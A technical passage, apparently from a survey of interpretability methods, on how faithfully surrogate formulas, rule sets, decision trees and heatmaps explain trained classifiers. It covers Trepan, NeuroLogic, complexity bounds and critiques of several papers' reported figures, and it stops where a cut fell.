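Going from three nodes to nine cuts the loss by a factor of about 700 but doesn't change the AUC. AUC depends only on how a score ranks the jets, and all these formulas rank them by n, with fewer particles giving a higher score. The extra nodes describe φ, and they matter to a physicist who needs calibrated probabilities. For decisions, the rule "quark if the jet has at most 39 particles" gives the same labels as the nine-node formula. At a threshold of 0.5, the three-node formula mislabels jets with 36 to 39 particles, but moving the threshold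 to 0.45 corrects this.

More features allow better ranking, at a cost in length. The best formula with two features had 15 nodes and an AUC of 0.860. With seven features available, a formula of 26 nodes used five of them:

0.89·tanh³(0.008·C²/(p²·(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008·S·r + 0.56/n) + 0.061.

Here C, p, S and r describe how the jet's energy, momentum and particle types are distributed. The formula's AUC was 0.874, the same as that of the network it imitated. At a strict threshold that accepts 30% of quark jets, the formula let through 1.47% of gluon jets and the network 1.39%. These figures measure each classifier's accuracy, not the formula's fidelity to the network. That network was a small one trained on the seven features, not ParticleNet-Lite, the larger classifier that the paper sets out to explain. Five numbers extracted from inside ParticleNet-Lite are enough for an AUC of 0.901.

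Five runs of the search at 26 nodes returned five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. One contains a sixth power and another a ninth power inside a hyperbolic tangent. Some of the other runs combine S and r differently from the formula above, so its product S·r is not necessarily a discovery about jets. Properties common to all the formulas, such as the five features they use, are better evidence about the network than the details of any one formula. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* uses a formula to describe what its network learned from 196 items but, appropriately, does not base any claim about performance on the agreement between the formula and the network.

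A very short formula can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Farina and Korotov (2025), in *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices*, trained a network to recognise monotone matrices, whose inverses have no negative entries. It was right about 99% of the time on equal numbers of monotone and other 7 × 7 matrices. They then ran PySR with a limit of ten nodes on the network's labels, coded as +1 for monotone and −1 for the rest. The list had four formulas, and the one they preferred was

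0.9720 + 0.0331/(1.5541 − |d|),

where d is the matrix's determinant. This is negative only when |d| lies between about 1.554 and 1.588, so with the natural threshold of zero it calls almost every matrix monotone. Moving the threshold to 0.972 turns it into a sensible rule, "monotone if |d| is below 1.554", which needs no formula. Even so, the formula is close to 1 for most matrices. On a balanced sample its squared error would be about twice that of a constant zero, so either the printed version contains a mistake or the 1,000 matrices in the search were nearly all monotone. Computing label agreement with the formula exactly as printed, rounded constants included, would have exposed the problem.

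## Explanations written as decision trees and rules

Farina and Korotov's formula for monotone matrices was most useful once reduced to the rule "monotone if |d| is below 1.554". Researchers have extracted rules and decision trees from trained classifiers since the late 1980s. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for deriving such symbolic descriptions.

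The methods differ mainly in what access to the classifier they need. Query-based methods, also called pedagogical, need only its outputs. They label a set of inputs with the classifier and fit a tree or rules to those labels, so they can explain any classifier, including one that a vendor keeps secret. Decompositional methods need access to a network's internal units. They write rules for individual neurons and link them into a chain from the inputs to the class. This can reveal combinations of features that the network has computed and that a tree might not find by itself.

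### Trepan, a tree grown from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced Trepan, the classic query-based method. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each test divides the training inputs among more branches. Trepan avoids this by making new inputs and labeling them with the network. For the loan classifier, it would work as follows.

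1. **Relabel the data.** Replace the true label of every training application with the network's decision.
2. **Choose where to grow the tree.** Each unfinished node gets the priority reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. A node with 30% of applicants and 80% agreement scores 0.06. One with 5% of applicants and 60% agreement scores 0.02 and has to wait.
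3. **Sample new inputs.** Generate applications until the node has at least 1,000, counting the real ones. Trepan draws each feature from its own distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the tests above the node. If the path to the node includes "repayments above $900", every new application has repayments above $900. The network labels them all.
4. **Choose a test.** Find the single condition with the best gain ratio, which compares how much a test reveals about the label with how finely it divides the inputs. Then try to extend that condition to an m-of-n test, such as "at least two of: income above $4,000, repayments below $900, no past default". The search adds one condition at a time and either keeps m or raises it by one.
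5. **Decide which branches are finished.** Sample more inputs for each new branch. It becomes a leaf once Trepan is 95% confident that at least 95% of its inputs have the same label. If every sampled input has the same label, 59 of them are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.
6. **Repeat** until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree has 15 tests.

Drawing each feature separately breaks the correlations in the data. This helps in the earlier example, where income and rent were correlated and the classifier used only income, because the sampled applications would show that rent has no effect. But the tree may use some of its 15 tests on applicants who could never exist.

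Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on networks for four two-class problems. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, on the true labels. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of the network's mistakes that the Trepan tree repeats.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Network's mistakes repeated |
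|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

As with the reduced sets, when there are two classes, the two functions disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. For the promoters, the error rates of the tree and the network add up to 21.8%, but the two disagree on only 14.3% of inputs. The sum counts twice the inputs that both get wrong, so both are wrong on half the difference, 3.75% of inputs. The network is wrong on 9.4%, so an auditor looking for its mistakes in this tree would miss most of them, although the tree's fidelity is 85.7%.

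Trepan's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's on all four datasets, with 10 against 155 for protein-coding DNA. But an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a single-condition test. Measured by the total number of conditions in their tests, Trepan's trees were much shorter for the DNA (36 against 155), slightly longer for heart disease and votes, and twice as long for promoters. The m-of-n form is still more compact where it fits, since expressing "at least two of three" otherwise takes five single-condition tests.

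Because Trepan only queries the model, it isn't limited to single networks. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven also applied it to groups of networks, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled elevators. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) traces tree extraction from support vector machines back to Barakat and Diederich, who used C4.5 in 2004. Martens and colleagues compared Trepan with C4.5 on such machines in 2007. According to Kopanja and colleagues, Trepan consistently did better than C4.5 and was about as comprehensible, but needed more computation.

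Kopanja and colleagues' own comparison of six extraction methods is less favourable to Trepan, but some of its figures look wrong. An ordinary decision tree had a fidelity of 100% on all eight datasets, but Kopanja and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the test inputs and apparently scored them on the same inputs, which favours memorisation. They also report an average of about 1,500 rules for Trepan on every dataset and rank it last for size. These averages rise by only two to six rules from each dataset to the next, with a standard deviation of 885 each time. This is roughly what would happen if the program kept adding new rules to the old ones through all 100 runs. If so, Trepan's trees had about two to six rules each. This would also explain its fidelity of only 41% on a dataset with ten classes, since a tree with three rules can predict at most three classes.

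Trepan does not guarantee how closely the finished tree matches the classifier. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents a related algorithm, TREPAC, that does. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high probability, the tree disagrees with the classifier on only a small share of inputs. With 20 candidate tests, for example, there are 640,000 trees that use three of them. By a textbook bound, if the chosen tree matches the classifier on all 328 of a random sample of inputs, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on at most 5% of inputs from the same distribution. A tree fixed in advance would need only 59 inputs, because the bound would not have to cover all 640,000 trees.

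### Reading the hidden units

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) demonstrates decompositional extraction on a network small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers. Its output should be the XOR of the inputs, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The method works backwards from the output and fits a small tree at each stage.

1. In the last hidden layer, one unit settles the class. If its value is at most −0.37 the class is 0, and otherwise it is 1.
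2. That condition holds when a certain unit in the layer below is at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
3. The lower unit is at most 0.22 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 when both are 1.

Chained together, these rules give class 0 when the inputs are equal and class 1 when they differ.

A query-based tree can fail badly on XOR. When the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network rounds them, half the inputs on each side of any single threshold belong to class 1, so no first test looks useful, however many queries the method makes. Trieu and Son used a version with ten features, only two of which mattered. Their best network was 96.3% accurate and its extracted rules 94.0%, while an ordinary tree trained on the true labels reached 84.4%. When three features mattered, accuracy was 91.9% for the network, 83.4% for the rules and 52.3% for the ordinary tree.

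Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network, not by counting how often the two give the same label. From the accuracies alone, the agreement could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% in the two-feature problem and from 75.3% to 91.5% in the three-feature one. The rules did help to shrink the network. They mentioned only a few of the 128 hidden units often, so Trieu and Son trained a new network with ten hidden units, which was just as accurate. But the number of rules grows in proportion to the network's size, and they concede that a person might find the resulting set hard to inspect.

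*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses neurons from one chosen layer rather than working through every layer. For each class, the method picks the neurons that best separate that class from the others and gives each a threshold. Every input becomes a list of yes-or-no values, one per neuron, and a decision tree turns these lists into rules. The method then explains each neuron's condition in terms of the input features, for instance with another small tree. Geng and colleagues compared it with ECLAIRE and CGXPlain, two earlier methods that also use hidden units. Each table cell gives fidelity to the network, accuracy on the true labels and the number of rules.

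| Dataset | ECLAIRE | CGXPlain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, ten features | 91.4% / 91.8% / 87 | 92.4% / 96.7% / 3.6 | 90.3% / 89.6% / 10.8 |
| Breast cancer, hormone receptor | 94.7% / 94.1% / 48 | 94.7% / 92.4% / 5.9 | 92.7% / 92.8% / 5.8 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.4% / 88.9% / 30 | 89.1% / 89.4% / 5.2 | 92.0% / 90.7% / 3.6 |
| Telescope images (MAGIC) | 87.4% / 84.6% / 392 | 91.5% / 84.4% / 7.4 | 90.8% / 84.6% / 6.0 |

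More rules did not mean higher fidelity. On the telescope data, ECLAIRE's 392 rules matched the network less often than CGXPlain's seven. C5.0, a query-based tree learner, had a fidelity of 85.4% with 58 rules on the same data, but only 53.0% on XOR, where it returned a single rule. The tumour-type row is weaker evidence than it looks because only 8.7% of those patients have the rarer type. Always predicting the common type would be 91.3% accurate, which is better than all three rule sets.

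Geng and colleagues also report that NeuroLogic's rules are far shorter, with 3.6 conditions on average for the telescope data against 11.6 for CGXPlain and 1,513 for ECLAIRE. ECLAIRE's figure can't be an average, because the telescope data have ten features and a rule needs at most a lower and an upper limit on each, or 20 conditions. It makes sense as the total over all 392 rules, which is about four per rule. NeuroLogic's figure must be an average, since its six rules need at least six conditions in total. If CGXPlain's figure is also a total, its rules are shorter overall, with 11.6 conditions against about 22 for NeuroLogic. On XOR, CGXPlain would have 10 conditions and NeuroLogic about 73. NeuroLogic would keep a clear advantage only for tumour type.

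Geng and colleagues then turned to a much larger network, a language model with 66 million parameters that sorts tweets into four emotions. Rules about neurons in its last layer were 80.58% accurate, against 80.59% for the network. These figures again measure accuracy rather than agreement, so the rules and the network could still disagree on many tweets. The rule set has 114 rules, with four to six conditions each on average, and people can't read them because every condition concerns a neuron. When Geng and colleagues translated the rules for sadness into words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", the F1 score was only 0.499. That beats a published dictionary of emotional words, at 0.297, but the readable rules are much less accurate than the rules about neurons.

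### Rules that do better than the network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses evolution to search for rules, much as symbolic regression searches for formulas. The search rewards rule sets for fidelity, meaning that they give the same labels as the network, and in one version also for having few conditions. However, the published results are accuracies on true labels.

Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks for three medical problems on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range, then tested the networks on other patients from the middle and on patients with extreme values. The table shows the results for the concise rules when the middle made up 80% of the data. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

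| Dataset | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, extremes | Rules, extremes | Conditions | Possible fidelity, extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 1.5 | 68.4% to 83.4% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.0 | 62.5% to 92.9% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 5.8 | 39.0% to 99.4% |

The breast cancer rules are impressive for diagnosis. With one or two conditions, they are almost 17 points more accurate than the network on patients at the extremes, who are unlike those it was trained on. But they explain the network less faithfully on these patients. The network made no mistakes on patients in the middle, so the rules' fidelity there equals their accuracy, 94.7%. At the extremes, their fidelity can't exceed 83.4%, because they are right about many patients whom the network gets wrong. Somebody who read the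 rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would overestimate its accuracy.

The network may not have contributed much to the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the true labels, without the network. When both searches rewarded shorter rules, the rules learned from the network were more accurate in only eight of 18 comparisons. Without that reward, they were more accurate more often but contained between 38 and 197 conditions.

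An auditor may have the network but not its training data. For this case, Kodavanti and colleagues generated random inputs within the range of each feature and labelled them with the network. The rules' accuracy then fell, for example from 90.0% to 83.5% for heart patients in the middle group. The researchers suggest that the network behaves erratically where it had little training data and that the rules copied this behaviour. If so, the rules became less accurate because they were more faithful to the network on the random inputs. Measuring how often the rules and the network agreed on real and random inputs would have shown whether this happened.

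### Checking a rule on every input

Suppose an extraction method returns the rule "if repayments exceed half of income, the network declines". A single approved applicant with such repayments refutes the rule, but confirming it is harder because it must hold for every possible applicant. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking whether a rule always holds is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. No known method does this quickly for all such networks, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

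Checking a rule is hard because the network's units can be on or off in so many combinations. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and standard software can check the rule quickly. But 50 units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, and Wurm's proof shows that, in general, we can't expect a shortcut. The proof takes any logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, and builds a network from it. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network's output reaches 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve these puzzles quickly.

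The result covers rules with one feature per condition, rules with weighted sums, m-of-n rules, and monotonicity rules such as "a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal". It concerns the worst case, so a particular small network may still be easy to check. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Craven and Shavlik mention that in 1995 Thrun described a way to check m-of-n rules against a network.

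Sampling takes little computation but gives a weaker assurance. If a rule holds on 3,000 random applicants who meet its condition, we can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than one in 1,000 such applicants, though the exceptions could all belong to one small group.

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules can replace a network entirely. A set is consistent if some network satisfies every rule in it, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. Wurm proves that a finite set of ordinary or m-of-n rules can be both only if the network's output is constant. Such rules can require the score to be between 4 and 5 whenever income is, but they can't require the score to equal income. Wherever the score varies, another network's score could vary slightly differently and still satisfy every rule. This limits explanations of scores, but it doesn't prevent a finite set of rules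 from determining every label, which is all that many explanations of a classifier have to do.

### Networks that are already formulas

Instead of extracting rules and then checking them, one can train a network that is itself a logical formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). A neuron computes one of these connectives exactly if it meets four conditions:

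- its inputs lie between 0 and 1
- every weight is −1, 0 or 1
- its activation function clips the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1
- its bias is 1 − p for "and" or n for "or", where p is the number of positive weights and n the number of negative ones

A negative weight puts "not" in front of its input. With two positive weights, a bias of −1 gives "x and y", and a bias of 0 gives "x or y". Whole-number weights alone don't make a neuron an "and" or an "or", because the bias must also fit. For inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron with three positive weights and a bias of −1 computes "at least two of three", the m-of-n test that Trepan uses. Leandro's procedure replaces such neurons with the closest formula it can find, so the result is only an approximation.

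If all the neurons meet the conditions, the formula's fidelity is perfect, because the formula and the network are the same function. But meeting the conditions lowers accuracy. Across six datasets and three ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers, average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%. Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and amounts to "not (this body shape or this jacket colour)". Its accuracy was 97.2%, although ten runs with the same training method averaged 71.4%.

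Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noisy labels, but a missing clause is a better explanation. The problem's published definition puts a robot in the class if either its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal, or its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The formula lacks the clause about the green jacket and sword, and adding it would change the label of 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%.

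A formula for heart disease is closer to real use. It combines five of 22 features, including blood pressure and the number of blocked vessels, and was 85.0% accurate. Its three neurons, as printed, also meet the conditions. But the training method averaged 60.0% accuracy on this dataset, with no variation over ten runs, so the formula evidently comes from a different run.

These networks learn from true labels, so they aren't surrogates. Somebody could train one on a black box's outputs instead, but the formula would then be exact only for the new network, and its agreement with the black box would still need measuring.

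### The same shapes in different forms

A rule whose conditions each test one feature describes a box-shaped region, while a single Gaussian term describes a ball. If the classifier accepts only inputs that resemble one typical case, so that its positive region is a ball, a Gaussian surrogate needs only one term. A single rule needs a lower and an upper limit for every feature and still can't match the ball.

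The largest box that fits inside a ball of radius r in d dimensions is a cube with sides of 2r/√d. Its share of the ball's volume falls quickly as d grows. A rule may do better if it also accepts some inputs outside the ball, so the last column shows how much of the ball a centred cube of equal volume covers.

| Features | Conditions in the rule | Largest cube inside the ball | Cube of equal volume |
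|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 63.7% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.4% | about 51% |

With ten features, a rule that accepts no inputs outside the ball misses almost all of it. The more lenient rule misses half of the ball and accepts an equal volume outside it. Adding rules improves coverage slowly. In two dimensions, a single rectangle inside the disc covers at most 63.7% of it, while the best pair of crossed rectangles covers 78.7% but needs twice as many conditions.

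Suppose the classifier's policy is "x₁ above 3 and x₂ below 5". One short rule describes this policy exactly, but no ball can, because the region has a square corner and no outer limit. Adding Gaussian terms brings the boundary closer but never makes it exact, because a straight piece of boundary produced by such a sum can't stop at a corner. The ball may still do well on a limited set of inputs. If x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 6 and x₂ from 2 to 8, a ball around (6, 2) with radius 3.25 labels 95.7% of inputs correctly, compared with 75% for always answering "no". But it mislabels an input at (20, 4), which satisfies the rule and lies far outside the ball.

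Rotating the axes changes the result again. A ball keeps its shape under any rotation, so a Gaussian term still fits it equally well. But rotating the square corner by 45 degrees turns its edges into diagonals like the boundary y = x discussed earlier, so an exact rule has to test weighted sums such as x₁ + x₂.

Neither rules nor Gaussian terms are simpler in general, because the number of parts a surrogate needs depends on how well its form fits the classifier's boundary. Rules are a natural first choice for a random forest, whose trees usually test one feature at a time, while a single Gaussian term suits a kernel machine that accepts one compact group. If the black box's type is unknown, an auditor can fit both forms to the same queries and compare their fidelity before choosing which to give readers.

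## How complex a faithful explanation must be

Describing a ball takes many rules, and describing a square corner takes many Gaussian terms, but each has a short description in the right form. Most functions have no short description in any form, and a counting argument shows how long their descriptions must be. It is less clear whether trained classifiers are among those functions.

### Parity

The parity of an n-bit input is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. XOR is the two-bit case. Any function that ignores even one of the n bits agrees with parity on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than guessing at random. To prove this, suppose g ignores bit i, and pair every input with the one that differs from it only in bit i. The two inputs in a pair have different parities because their numbers of ones differ by one. But g outputs the same value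 for both, so it matches parity on exactly one of them. The pairs cover all the inputs, so g matches parity on exactly half.

Being able to test different bits for different inputs barely helps a decision tree match n-bit parity. If the path to a leaf tests fewer than n bits, half the inputs that reach the leaf have an odd number of 1s, so the leaf classifies half its inputs correctly. Only a leaf whose path tests all n bits does better, and it covers a single input. To agree with ten-bit parity on 90% of inputs, a tree therefore needs at least 820 of these single-input leaves, out of a possible 1,024.

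A single Gaussian term depends on all ten bits but predicts their parity little better than chance. For inputs of 0 and 1, xᵢ² equals xᵢ, so the squared distance to the center z is linear in x, and the term's spherical boundary separates the inputs exactly as a flat boundary would. The best flat boundary gives the rule "even if there are at most four ones, odd otherwise", which is right on 638 of the 1,024 inputs, or 62.3%.

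Yet parity is easy to explain, because it depends only on whether the number of ones is odd. So when one functional form fails, another may still work. On the QSAR data, for example, a weighted sum of features worked where a single Gaussian term had failed.

### Counting all functions

To rule out every form at once, we can count. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, and a two-class function is a list of 2ⁿ answers, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. At most about 2^s of them have a description of s bits, whatever language we use. Each function we can describe is within error ε of the functions that differ from it on at most ε·2ⁿ inputs. For ε up to one half, there are at most 2^(H(ε)·2ⁿ) of these, where H is the binary entropy used earlier for description length. Descriptions of s bits therefore reach at most about 2^(s + H(ε)·2ⁿ) functions. To reach most of the 2^(2ⁿ), we need

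s ≥ about (1 − H(ε))·2ⁿ.

For n = 10, the full list of answers has 1,024 bits, and the bound gives these lengths.

| Permitted disagreement ε | Bits that most functions need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 941 |
| 10% | 544 |
| 25% | 193 |
| 40% | 30 |

The threshold is sharp, since with 530 bits instead of 544 we can match fewer than one function in 1,000 with at most 10% error. Each extra input bit doubles the required explanation length, so at n = 20 and ε = 0.1 most functions need about 557,000 bits.

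### Why trained classifiers are not typical

The bound applies to most functions, but a trained classifier is not a random draw from all of them. With 100 yes-or-no features, a typical function needs about 7 × 10²⁹ bits even at 10% error, more than any computer can store. A network with 5,000 weights of 16 bits each can be described in about 80,000 bits, so it can't compute a typical function.

Training also favours the simpler functions a network can compute. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven binary inputs, for which there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and measured the complexity of each resulting function by how well its list of 128 answers compressed. The probability of getting any particular function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity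 rose. But the number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, so in ordinary networks the two effects nearly cancelled, and simple functions turned up about as often as complex ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported such a bias in a smaller network with seven inputs.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks predicted well when the target function was simple and poorly when it was complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training inputs did no better than chance on the other 64. A classifier that predicts new cases well is therefore unusual among the functions that fit its training data.

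None of this shows that a trained classifier has a readable surrogate. An 80,000-bit description is short compared with 2¹⁰⁰ bits but still far too long to read, and a list of answers can compress well without making sense to a person. The counting bound doesn't rule out a readable surrogate either, so we have to measure the trade-off curve between understandability and fidelity for each classifier.

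### Limits from algorithmic information theory

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to say more about individual classifiers. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Rao then defines two functions for a classifier f:

- ε_f(k) is the lowest error that any surrogate with K(g) ≤ k can attain
- κ_f(δ) is the lowest complexity at which some surrogate has an error of at most δ

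The error can be an average over a distribution of inputs or the largest error on any input. In the terms used earlier, ε_f(k) is the trade-off curve when Ω is K and G contains every function a computer can compute.

Rao's central theorem is that a surrogate g with lower complexity K than f must differ from f on some input. If g equalled f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be just as low. But K depends only on the function, so even a very large network can have a low K. If a network with a million weights has learned "approve incomes above $4,000", a one-line surrogate can match it perfectly. To apply the theorem to a particular network, we would have to know that no short program computes the same function, and there is no general method for finding K.

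The next result concerns smooth functions. Suppose f takes d inputs between 0 and 1 and is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Rao shows that

κ_f(δ) = O((L/δ)^d · log(L/δ)).

The surrogate cuts the input space into mᵈ cubes and gives every point in a cube f's score at the cube's centre. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cube, so the error is at most δ once m reaches L√d/(2δ). With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the surrogate needs 64 cubes for two input variables and about 10¹² for ten.

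Rao's upper bound on the complexity of explaining a smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It shows how much complexity is sufficient, so it does not support Rao's conclusion that explanations become exponentially more complex as inputs are added. For example, f(x) = x₁ is 1-Lipschitz in any number of dimensions and can be explained in one short line. Rao also claims a lower bound, that the worst-case error is at least about L·2^(−k/d) for every L-Lipschitz f, but this is false for a constant f, which has a short and perfect surrogate. Even if the lower bound were true, it would require only about d·log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d, not exponentially.

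A correct version of the claim has to be about most functions, as in the counting argument. Suppose we cut the space into mᵈ cubes and put either a bump or a dent of height L/(2m) at the centre of each. All 2^(mᵈ) resulting functions are L-Lipschitz. If δ is below L/(2m), we can tell from a surrogate with a worst-case error of δ which cubes have bumps. No surrogate can therefore be this accurate for two of the functions, and most of them need surrogates of about mᵈ bits. With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ten inputs, we can take m = 4, which gives about a million bits. So the complexity does grow exponentially with the number of inputs for some smooth functions, but smoothness alone doesn't tell us whether a given classifier is one of them. Rao also points out that if the data lie close to a surface of lower dimension, the exponent is the dimension of that surface, which could make a great difference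 for images.

Rao's theorem about random functions is too strong. It says that any surrogate has at least 25% error unless its description is nearly as long as the full list of 2ⁿ answers. But a surrogate that stores 60% of the answers and gives the more common of the remaining answers everywhere else is wrong on at most half of the other 40%, or 20% of all inputs. The correct threshold for 25% error, given by the counting bound, is about 0.19·2ⁿ bits.

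### What follows for regulation

Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. To prove this, Rao assumes that people can understand programs only up to some fixed length and that K(f) exceeds that length. The central theorem then implies that every understandable surrogate differs from f on at least one input.

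This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that K(f) grows without limit as systems become more capable. The second is that program length measures what people can understand. The third is that the choice of programming language changes K only by a negligible constant. Rao's third assumption may hold for a program of a million bits, but it may not for an explanation of a few hundred bits. For example, "looks like a handwritten 7" is a short explanation for a person, but a computer with no data on handwritten digits would need a much longer one.

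The proof's most important assumption is that error means worst-case error. For a classifier, a single disagreement makes the worst-case error maximal. A surrogate that disagreed with the bank about one possible applicant in a trillion would fail this standard, though most regulators would call its error negligible. The proof does not work for average error.

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But as Rao describes it, the article doesn't require a short function that matches the system on every input, so the theorem doesn't apply. Rao's practical advice is better than the theorem behind it. Rao recommends that a rule about explanations state the greatest complexity and the greatest error it permits, for a stated purpose and set of inputs.

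Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more careful inequality, which also covers systems with random outputs. Up to small terms,

(the system's average surprise at correct outputs) + (length of a completely faithful explanation) ≥ (average complexity of a correct output, given its input).

If correct outputs are complex, a system that predicts them well can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding an explanation, which is enough for an impossibility proof. The theorem barely constrains a two-class classifier, because each correct output is a single bit and the bound is therefore at most a small constant. To get a useful limit for the bank's classifier, one would have to treat the decisions on a long list of applications as one output. The theorem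 also rules out only completely faithful explanations, so it still allows approximate surrogates. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

### The explanation gap for heatmaps

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar trade-off for heatmaps of image classifiers. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the score, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change f. It usually looks grainy, so most methods smooth it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The result is the gradient of f̃, a blurred version of f, so the user unknowingly reads an explanation of a surrogate.

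Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over the data:

gap(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

This measures how closely the gradients agree, not the outputs. If f̃ is f plus 5, the gradient gap is zero, though many labels may differ. If f̃(x) is f(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x), the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradients differ by up to 10.

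Most smoothing methods never construct f̃ explicitly, so the researchers used a proxy for the gap: the difference in average spatial frequency between the plain gradient's heatmap and the method's heatmap. Average spatial frequency is high for grainy images and low for smooth ones. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The second pair of columns is for a network with a smoothed version of ReLU.

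| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Smoothed: frequency | Smoothed: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

For the ReLU network, smoother heatmaps came with a larger gap. Changing the network's units roughly halved the frequency of the plain gradient without creating a gap. This supports the view that an explanation's complexity comes partly from the classifier, and that a developer can reduce it in advance. Changing the units doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain the network already in use. The effect on accuracy is also unclear, because training stopped at a fixed accuracy to keep the networks comparable.

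The stand-in is much weaker than the definition because it compares only how grainy two heatmaps are. A heatmap that highlighted the wrong corner of the photograph could score a gap of zero. This insensitivity to shifts is a serious defect for judging faithfulness, though Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage. The gap of zero for guided backpropagation therefore doesn't show that its heatmaps match the gradient. For networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, Grad-CAM had the largest gap in both designs tested, 0.130 for a ResNet and 0.041 for a vision transformer.

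### Finding the few features that matter

Despite the limits above, a particular classifier may still depend mostly on a few features, and an algorithm can search for them. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a set K of at most k features that largely determines the classifier's output. (This K is a set, not Kolmogorov complexity.) They draw a random input x and another random input z with the same values on K. The error of K is the probability that the classifier gives x and z different labels.

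Code the labels as +1 and −1, and let f_K(x) be the average label of all inputs that match x on K. If a share p of those inputs has the label +1, the average is 2p − 1, and two random members of the group get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). This equals (1 − (2p − 1)²)/2, so over all groups

error of K = ½(1 − E[f_K(x)²]).

When the features are fair coin flips, E[f_K²] is the sum of the classifier's squared correlations with the parities of all subsets of K. Over all subsets of the full feature set, these squares add up to 1. If the classifier is the parity of a hidden set S, its squared correlation is 1 with the parity of S and 0 with every other parity. The error is then 0 if K contains all of S and ½ otherwise, which agrees with the pairing argument.

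The algorithm works in three stages.

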